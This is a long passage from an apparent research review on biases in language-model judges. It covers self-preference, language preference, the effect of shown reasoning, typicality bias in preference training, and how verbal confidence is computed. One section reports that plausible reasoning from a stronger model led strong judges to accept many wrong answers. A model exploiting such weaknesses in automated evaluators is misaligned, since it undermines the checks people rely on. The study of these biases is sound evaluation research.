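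They suggest that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the one it agrees with. To test this, they set style against agreement. The judge saw its original choice with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge. The three larger models became more inclined to choose the correct option, while the two smaller models became less inclined.

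Agreement is harder to remove than style because judges need their beliefs to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the synonyms made one of the better judges, DeepSeek-V3, less accurate overall when the researchers also applied them in cases where the judge's own answer was correct, though six of the nine judges became more accurate.

### A taste that models share

Agreement may also explain why self-preference almost disappears in some tasks. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of choices between human-written and model-written descriptions, the own-model premium (the extra share of choices that judges gave to their own model's text) was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for research papers and 5.4 for films. The premium for all three together was 1.9 points, as reported earlier.

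To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's own model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the assignments gave a premium at least as large. A true premium of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one below about 3.4 could easily have gone undetected. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as an interest.

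The five models' shared preference is much larger, and it extends beyond GPT-4's product descriptions to GPT-3.5's, which the models chose in 55% to 76% of comparisons and people chose in 29%. The judges clearly favoured model-written text, but it hardly mattered whether the text was their own.

All the descriptions of a product conveyed the same facts, so a judge's choice could not reflect disagreement about the facts. Żatuchin applied the same method to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The own-model premium in that experiment was about 15 points. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer the model would already give, so a preference for its own text in that experiment is also a preference for its own answer.

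Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares a judge's own mistakes with those of other models. A preference for all model-written text would affect both, so it cannot produce a ratio above 1. It could, however, distort any reference made from models' votes. Chen and colleagues' reference agreed with human verdicts on 74 of 100 pairs, and preferences that models share and people do not could explain some of the disagreement.

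### Preference within a family

Models from the same family tend to be trained similarly and to write similarly, so a judge may favour text from another model in its family much as it favours its own. Awuni and colleagues tested this without letting any judge grade its own text. They used 194 prompts and two sizes of model from each of four families, and had every family judge every pair of answers in both orders. As noted in the previous section, all four families received more support from their own judges than from other families' judges.

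Answer quality did not explain the effect of shared family. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 pairs, and adding that verdict to the regression changed the coefficient for shared family only from 0.370 to 0.382. Adding the judge's token likelihood, as described earlier, had a much larger effect. Sharing a family then multiplied an answer's odds of winning the judge's support by about 1.12, down from about 1.35. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

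Token likelihood predicted the judges' support, but a general measure of how similar two models' texts were in meaning and style did not. This is some of the better evidence that predictability affects judges' support, though it is only a correlation, and the likelihoods covered only the opening of each answer.

On code, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B marked its own failed programs as correct at about six times the rate for unrelated models' failed programs. For failed programs by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, the rate was about nine times that for unrelated models. Predictability does not readily explain this family effect, and neither does authorship, since GPT-oss-120B did not write GPT-5's programs. GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to spot, or the two models may have misunderstood some problems in the same way.

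### Which explanations can hold together

Quality is compatible with all the other explanations because it accounts for a different part of the result. If a judge chooses its own answers 73% of the time and should choose them 66% of the time, quality doesn't explain the remaining 7 percentage points. A shared taste for model-written text can also coexist with self-preference, since it raises the scores of all such text and a judge may raise the scores of its own text further.

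Predictability, agreement and beliefs about authorship can all contribute to that bonus, but they are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A model writes what it finds probable, which in factual tasks is often what it would judge correct. It is also more likely to believe it wrote a text if it thinks the text is good. Still, the whole bonus is hard to attribute to any one of these factors. Predictability alone cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical selection, and recognition of its own text cannot explain why a judge favours text from a related model.

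The size of the effect also varies across tasks, which fits the agreement explanation fairly well. The effect is large when strong models check their own code, where a misunderstanding can affect both the program and the verdict, and close to zero for product descriptions and lists of story elements. A useful test would be to give the judge other models' programs that contain exactly the same mistake as its own. If it passed those just as often, the cause would be the shared mistake. If it passed only its own, authorship or style would be more likely.

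### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel of models from several families, so that no one model's tendencies decide the verdict. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of five judges, each from a different family. For GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.18 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet's code, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On instruction following, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

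GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its favouritism alone could not have produced the remaining 4.18. At least two other judges had to miss the same mistake each time, which again suggests that GPT-5's mistakes are unusually hard to spot. The judges' errors were also correlated in general. On tests that every model had failed, where the correct verdict was always "fail", the judges' verdicts agreed more than they would have if their errors were independent.

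The choice of judges on a panel can change the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel, which had one judge from each of their four model families, to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The verdict, whether a win or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel made up only of Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, but mostly because Gemma's choices largely followed the order of the answers. Gemma picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A judge that ignored order and independently picked a given answer with probability p each time would reverse itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

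A panel also cannot correct a preference that all its members share. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, the five judges came from four developers, and a majority vote among them would still have favoured GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than people did.

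## Judging the same answer in another language or with its reasoning interrupted

Self-preference experiments cannot easily separate predictability from authorship, because a judge usually predicts its own text best. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by changing how an answer is presented without changing whether it is correct. One translates the answer, and the other adds irrelevant sentences to the accompanying reasoning.

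### English answers against answers in other languages

Zhou and colleagues used MMMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions that professionals translated from English into 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. They kept 11,478 questions and paired the correct option for each with a wrong one. The judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, the multilingual model Aya Expanse 32B, and two models trained specifically for judging, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus. The researchers instructed the judges to ignore the language of the answers and choose one of the two.

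In the mixed-language comparisons, one answer was in English and the other in a second language. The correct answer could be in either language, and so could the question, which gives four arrangements. For each question language, the researchers computed

English preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

Suppose a judge chooses between an English answer and a Swahili one, and is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 60% of the time when it is in Swahili. Its English preference is the difference, 20 points. It chose the English answer 80% of the time when that answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong, or 60% overall if the two cases are equally common. A judge with no language preference would choose the English answer half the time.

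When the question was in English, the judges mostly preferred English answers. When it was in the other language, Aya still almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the language of the question, and Prometheus 2's preference varied from language to language. A Chinese question makes a Chinese answer more predictable, so M-Prometheus behaved much as a judge that favoured predictable text would. Aya's preference for English is harder to explain that way.

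### How much perplexity explains

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the language bias was a bias towards low perplexity. Before measuring perplexity, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the style of the judge's own answer to the question, and they counted only the tokens that carried the substance. The weak correlation mentioned earlier, about −0.3 to −0.4, came from M-Prometheus and held in all four arrangements. Squaring it shows that perplexity is associated with about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

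Language affected preference even at equal perplexity. For any given difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The researchers also compared a regression that predicted preference from perplexity alone with one that added the language pair. Adding the language pair improved the prediction most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

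Perplexity therefore does not seem to be the whole cause, and these results do not establish that it is even a partial one. A judge that has learned the answer to a question will usually give that answer a high probability and also choose it. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on the substance of the answer, so some of their correlation probably reflects what the judge has learned, and would appear even if smooth wording had no effect on its choices.

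Measurement error has the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues could not check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites, and they acknowledge that noise in the perplexity scores may make language look more important than it is. If Yoruba answers are harder for a judge to predict and the scores measure this poorly, the language variable will capture what the scores missed. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages. A model may split a Yoruba word into many pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so an unfamiliar word can get a misleadingly low score.

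### Translation and the judge's competence

Translating an answer also changes how well the judge can interpret it. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen3 model did little better than chance. A judge with poor comprehension of Yoruba may reasonably choose the English answer because it is the only one it can check, so its choice need not reflect a preference for fluent text.

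Comparing an answer with its translation reduces this problem, since neither version is more correct. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) did this in English and Chinese with 419 instructions and four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges could declare a tie, and did so in 82% to 98% of comparisons. When they chose a version, all four favoured Chinese more often than English. Zhou and colleagues did not allow ties, so a slight preference for English could have decided many of their comparisons.

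When Yin's judges had to tell a better answer from a worse one, translating the instruction and both answers into Chinese still changed 11% to 14% of verdicts and made all four judges less accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.8% to 72.8%. Swapping the order of the two answers in English changed about as many verdicts (9% to 15%). The judges were evidently unstable across languages without favouring English. However, GPT-4.1 Mini produced the translations, so the Chinese answers may have had the predictable style of model-written text, which could have offset a preference for English.

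Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, kept the language the same within each pair. In 30 languages, GPT-4o compared a human-written text with a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. It chose the back-translated version more often in languages with little training text, and the versions that judges chose tended to be more predictable. This is again a correlation, and back-translation can introduce errors as well as change style. The bias score is the share of consistent verdicts that went to the machine version, so a judge scoring 25%, as one conventionally fine-tuned judge did, still chose the human text in three quarters of those verdicts.

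### Showing the judge the reasoning

A judge usually sees only an answer, but many models now write out their reasoning first, and a developer could show the judge both. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how seeing the reasoning affects verdicts. A model answered questions from two factual and two mathematical sets, and ten judges assessed each answer with and without the reasoning. The prompt told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" could mean either doubt or disagreement.

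The table gives results for five judges on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were right.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77%, 92% | 90%, 97% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% |
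| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% |

The two weaker judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw the reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors is partly right, but Claude Sonnet mostly became stricter. The gap between its acceptance of right and wrong answers shrank from 62 to 48 points, but its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek's gap grew slightly, from 46 to 52 points.

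Strong judges were much easier to mislead when the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes better reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted from 17% to 87%, and the share that Claude Sonnet accepted from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest this was because the reasoning looked plausible and well structured. It may also have contained specific false claims that the judges took as evidence, so the result does not show that smooth writing alone persuaded them.

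### Adding irrelevant sentences

To isolate fluency, Tu and colleagues disrupted the reasoning by adding a block of four true but irrelevant sentences before or after it. The sentences covered the length of the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in the human body, and the largest ocean and highest mountain. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted. For comparison, 44.8% of all answers were right.

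| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | Block before reasoning | Block after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With the block in front, Qwen3-8B accepted about as many answers as it did without any reasoning. This is consistent with smooth reasoning having raised its acceptance rate and the block having removed that effect. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek accepted answers at far lower rates than they did without reasoning, which suggests that they treated the block as evidence against the answers. DeepSeek accepted so few answers that it can have accepted at most about 2% of the correct ones.

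A careful judge might have some reason for this, since a sudden mention of the Pacific Ocean could mean that the writer is unreliable or that someone has tampered with the text. But the sentences don't affect whether the answer is correct, and a judge that distrusted the reasoning could have assessed the answer alone.

The block also probably did not make the text less fluent in the sense that matters here. The original reasoning remained complete and uninterrupted. Tu and colleagues did not measure perplexity, but the added sentences are textbook facts that a model can easily predict once each has begun, so they might even have lowered the average perplexity of the whole text. The block certainly made the text less relevant. Making one of the four facts false had a small and inconsistent effect by comparison, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance from 18.4% to 13.4% with the block in front and raising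 Llama's from 92.8% to 95.0%.

### A test with matched paraphrases

A cleaner test would give a judge two versions of the same answer, in the same language and matched for meaning, length and relevance, that differ only in how predictable the wording is. This would be the closest equivalent of the human experiments that print the same sentence in a colour that is easy or hard to read.

In an earlier study of search engines, *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite documents at different temperatures, which changed their perplexity while largely preserving their meaning. Human annotators checked the quality of the rewrites. On three collections of documents, the search model ANCE gave higher relevance scores to rewrites with lower perplexity, with correlations stronger than −0.8. However, these correlations were between averages at each temperature, which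 leave out most of the variation between individual documents.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity by comparing human documents with model rewrites:

effect = average difference in relevance score / average difference in perplexity

The formula assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of search model and collection, and significantly so in ten. But if a rewrite is also clearer than the original, the formula counts the benefit of clarity as an effect of perplexity. A test of judges should therefore compare rewrites with other rewrites.

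Versions of an answer that are matched for meaning must also sound equally certain. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in several styles, and six models reviewed the rewritten papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher than the cautious one for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. Typical features of native or non-native English made almost no difference, with the native version scoring higher for 19% of papers and lower for 21%. To check that the experiment could have detected a preference for native English, the researchers told three of the reviewers to give weight to style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. A test of predictability needs a similar check, because a null result would otherwise mean little.

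Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, found something similar when 11 models checked scientific claims against a table or figure. Having a language model improve a claim's fluency hardly affected the verdicts. For claims that the evidence supported, the average probability of the verdict "support" changed by between −2.4 and +0.7 percentage points. A more cautious tone raised it by 1.8 to 6.2 points, perhaps rightly, since "about 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". Polishing probably made the claims more predictable, so the small effect of polishing is some evidence that predictability matters little when the judge can see the relevant table or figure, though Wu and colleagues did not measure perplexity. Preserving meaning also proved hard, as annotators judged only 81.8% of the rewrites they examined to be consistent with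 the original.

Length is easier to control. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) kept the two answers in most test pairs within a factor of two in length, because the judge they examined began to favour longer answers beyond that ratio. Paraphrases of one short answer could easily be kept within a few words of each other in length.

Even well-matched paraphrases may differ in unmeasured ways, since an unusual phrase is often also clumsy. Using two judges from different model families would help separate predictability from writing quality. A third model would write many paraphrases of each answer, and the researchers would keep pairs in which one version was more predictable to the first judge and the other was more predictable to the second. Both judges should prefer the same version if it is better written, but each should prefer the version it can predict more easily if predictability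 matters. Since neither judge wrote the text, the result could not be explained by a judge recognising its own work.

The test should include both right and wrong answers, and each judge should assess every answer once in each wording. As with repetition in people, predictable wording might only make a judge more lenient, or it might also make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Such a test would need only around 370 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that rewording would change 12% of verdicts, about as many as translation did in Yin's experiment. Finding enough pairs that differ in predictability and still pass a human check would probably take more work than running the judges.

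## Whether training teaches judges to prefer predictable writing

If judges favour predictable text, they may have learned to do so from people. Post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, usually uses ratings of answers, many of them from people. These raters may favour wording that is easy to process, as people do in the fluency experiments, and a model trained on their ratings could learn the same preference.

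### Familiar wording in human ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They estimated its size from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's mean log-probability under two base models (models that have not had post-training), Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted

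log odds that raters find A more helpful than B = α × (mean log-probability of A − mean log-probability of B)

If α were zero, predictability would make no difference to the ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.57, an answer with half the perplexity of the other answer has odds of 2^0.57, or about 1.5 to 1, of getting the higher helpfulness rating, a probability of about 60%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, α fell to 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

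Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may have been right to prefer the more predictable one. The correctness ratings may also be unreliable. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. If familiar wording also hides errors, the more familiar of two answers rated equally correct may be the less correct one, and α would understate the bias.

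Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because they could not control for correctness in these datasets. The ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### How a bias in ratings sharpens probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train on such ratings, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

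r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and q is the answer's true quality. p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is an error that depends only on the prompt. Training looks for new probabilities p(y | x) that maximise

average reward − β × average of log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

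with both averages taken over the new model's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving. Without a penalty, the model would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

At the maximum, r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability to that answer would raise the total. Solving for p gives

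p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β]

where ∝ means "equal apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1". The typicality term in the reward contributes exp[(α/β) log p₀], which is p₀ raised to the power α/β. The error ε is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears into the constant, leaving

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp[q(x, y) / β]

Suppose the starting model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the trained model's probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty would bring the first joke's probability closer to 100%. Without the bias, the exponent would be 1 and the probabilities would not change.

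When answers differ in quality, the last factor favours the better one. But a familiar falsehood gets more reward than the truth if α times its advantage in log-probability exceeds the truth's advantage in quality.

The HelpSteer estimates of α cannot be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 is equivalent to a whole-answer α of 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, not 6.7. The effect could still be substantial, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If one 100-token answer has a mean log-probability per token 0.3 higher than another's, the bias multiplies its odds against the other by exp(0.57 × 0.3 / 0.1), or about 5.5.

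### Other reasons why output narrows

The derivation shows that typicality bias would narrow a model's output, but other things narrow it too. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, differed from one another in meaning after each stage of training. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. It then fell to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same goal as RLHF but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of the loss therefore came before the model had learned from any preferences, although the people who chose the example answers may also have preferred familiar text. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can make output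 more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

Preference training can also narrow output without any typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, RLHF and DPO greatly amplify the majority's preference. For example, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the usual model of preferences puts A's reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(4.1), or about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model then gives A about 98% of the time.

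In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models' next-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage of training, including the last, in which a program checked the answers and rewarded only those that passed. More concentrated probabilities are therefore not evidence that a model's raters favoured familiar text.

### Reward models as judges

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict how much they would like an answer. It is in effect a judge trained on human ratings, so it should learn any typicality bias directly from those ratings.

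In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word reply to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common English words generally scored higher. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. But positive words are common in English, and after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the counts were two, five and eight, respectively. They compare the remaining pattern to the mere exposure effect in people and suggest that it may come from the base model rather than the ratings. A common word is also not necessarily a predictable answer to the question.

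In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and computed how much more predictable each answer was, in context, to one language model than to nine others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. Individual correlations were as large as 0.2 to 0.4, but some were positive and others negative, so reward models gave higher scores to the styles of some language models and lower scores to those of others. Because the measure subtracts what the other models find predictable, it cannot detect a preference for text that all of them predict easily.

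A judge can also end up with a stronger preference than the people whose ratings it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined preference data in which raters chose the answer with technical jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had any. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate five features: jargon, length, list formatting, vagueness and flattery. Across these features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with those of a new group of people. The study did not test predictability, but a slight bias towards it in the ratings could grow in the same way.

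### Two model families as writers

A developer may also use the assistant itself as a judge. If post-training made the assistant both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing, it would reward other models for becoming more predictable too. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in the main part of their study, whose attempt to vary predictability was discussed earlier. They followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training. OLMo-2 has a base model and versions after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral-7B and has only the SFT and DPO stages.

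Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured each story's surprise score, which is the mean negative log-probability of its tokens, or the logarithm of its perplexity. The scoring model saw the writing prompt before the story, but the average excludes the prompt's tokens. The table gives two versions of the score. The first comes from the other family's base model, which had no part in the writer's training. The second is the score from the fully trained model in the writer's family minus the score from that family's base model, so a negative number means that training made that kind of story more predictable for that family.

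| Writer | Surprise to the other family's base model | Trained score minus base score, own family |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

Trained writers were more predictable to an outside model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. For Zephyr, perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9. Almost all of the change happened at SFT, as did most of Tülu's loss of diversity. DPO made the stories no more predictable to the outside model, although typicality bias should have its effect at that stage.

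Within each family, stories became more familiar at every stage up to DPO, and the order was the same for all ten prompts. The first and last rows for each family exaggerate the change, because the models that wrote those stories also helped to score them, and a model predicts its own stories easily. The two middle stages of OLMo-2, which do not have this problem, show the same trend. Part of the change comes from a general chatbot style, since the same stories also tended to be more familiar to the other family's trained model (correlations of 0.68 and 0.80).

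### The same models as judges

Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They used this method instead of asking for a written verdict because base models cannot reliably follow instructions. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. In a second version, the sentence was about which story was more creative.

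The researchers first tested whether each judge could tell a real story from a scrambled one. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies of the same stories whose words were in random order. To pass, it had to prefer the real story at least 80% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 50%. This check was needed because a model that cannot judge stories still outputs probabilities, so one that learned to judge during training might look as if it had acquired a bias.

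All seven judges passed when asked which story was better, scoring 88% to 100%. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed, but all five trained models failed. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". Most of the other trained models tended to answer "A" regardless of the order. The results for "better" are therefore more trustworthy.

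In the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The two stories in a pair had the same prompt but came from different training stages. For each judge, the researchers fitted

p(X) = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (log length of X − log length of Y)

where p(X) is the probability that the judge chooses story X over story Y. The surprise scores came from the base model of the family that wrote the stories. The last term holds length fixed, so that b measures only how the choice changes with predictability. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story, and if training had strengthened that preference, b would have become more negative from one stage to the next.

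| Judge | b for "better" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | −0.03 to +0.20 |

The two stories in an average pair for OLMo-2's judges differed in surprise by 0.40. Multiplying that difference by b gives a preference for the more predictable story of about 2.3 percentage points in the base model and 2.8 in the final one, an increase of half a point. No trained judge's estimated preference grew by as much as one point, and the estimate for Zephyr's DPO model fell.

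Ten prompts are too few to rule out a somewhat larger effect. To bound the effect, the researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times and refitted the base and trained judges together each time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on growth in the preference was 2.7 points for an average pair and about five points for pairs with a larger difference in surprise than 90% of the others. OLMo-2's small initial preference could therefore have doubled without the study detecting it.

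Training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges favoured longer stories more strongly with each stage of training. OLMo-2's base model favoured shorter stories, and that preference was more than twice as strong in the final model. When the question was which story was more creative, the order of the stories affected the answers of OLMo-2's final model much more than those of its base model.

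### How far the result reaches

The study is evidence against the idea that post-training gives a model a strong general preference for the kind of predictable writing it learns to produce. The derivation from typicality bias is consistent with this result because it concerns the probabilities of the answers a model writes, not its judgments of stories. Training can change how a model writes without much changing how it judges.

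The result is less of a challenge to earlier findings that judges favour low-perplexity text, because those studies tested finished models, which could have had the preference before post-training began. OLMo-2's base model is the only judge in the table whose interval excludes zero. The result also doesn't count against typicality bias in human raters, because Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the rating.

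Even the sign of b is uncertain. Models from later stages wrote more predictable stories, so a judge that seems to respond to predictability may be responding to something else that changed between stages. When Nik Khah and Bahreini added the difference in stage to the regression, the final OLMo-2 judge's b went from −0.069 to +0.011. They tried to solve this problem by varying predictability within a single stage, but were unsuccessful.

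The study also did not test self-preference, because no judge evaluated stories by its own family. Writing from a trained model's own family was especially familiar to it, beyond the general chatbot style. The pairs it judged lacked that extra familiarity, so a judge might favour it without the study detecting this. Larger models might behave differently, and some stories stopped mid-sentence because the researchers cut them off at 220 tokens.

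The stories were also fiction, so neither story in a pair was true or false, and post-training could affect judgments of fact differently. Testing the same seven models on true and false answers in more and less predictable wording would show whether training makes them more likely to accept false answers when the wording is predictable.

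## What a model's verbal confidence is based on

A model's stated confidence in its answer could simply reflect how predictable the answer was. The model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and it might say "almost certain" whenever those probabilities were high. On this readout account, verbal confidence carries no information beyond log-probability. On the rival evaluation account, the model assesses the finished answer separately, using information that did not determine which tokens it wrote. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between first-order and second-order confidence in people and animals.

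If the readout account is correct, verbal confidence reflects something like retrieval fluency, which raises people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A model that only reads off probabilities will be confident in any wrong answer to which it assigned a high probability. Under the other account, the model evaluates its answer afterwards, so it can give the same wrong answer and still report low confidence in it.

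In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four now-obsolete models label each of their answers "certain" or "uncertain". On questions people typed into Google, these labels correlated only weakly with log-probability, at 0.22 to 0.37. This makes it less likely that the labels depend on log-probability alone, but having only two labels would weaken the correlation even if they did. Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its stated confidence changes.

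### Locating a confidence signal

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions, usually in a few words, and got 77% of them right. A second prompt then showed it a question and its answer, followed by a newline and instructions to rate the chance that the answer was correct, using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and Gemma then gave its rating.

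A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations at the newline can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a rating. If these activations already contain a confidence signal, the model has evaluated its answer without being asked to. Otherwise, it must work out its confidence later in the prompt.

The first test was steering, which Marks and Tegmark had used to make a model treat false statements as true. Kumaran and colleagues took the average newline activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated with high confidence and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not just represent correctness. Adding this difference at the newline in other prompts raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25.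 Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but only in later layers, mostly 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline, a control, had no effect.

Patching tested whether the newline alone could restore lost confidence. The researchers replaced the tokens of a confidently rated answer with averages from other prompts, and Gemma's rating dropped to the lowest class. They then put back the original activation at one position in one layer and computed

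recovery = (restored rating − disrupted rating) / (original rating − disrupted rating)

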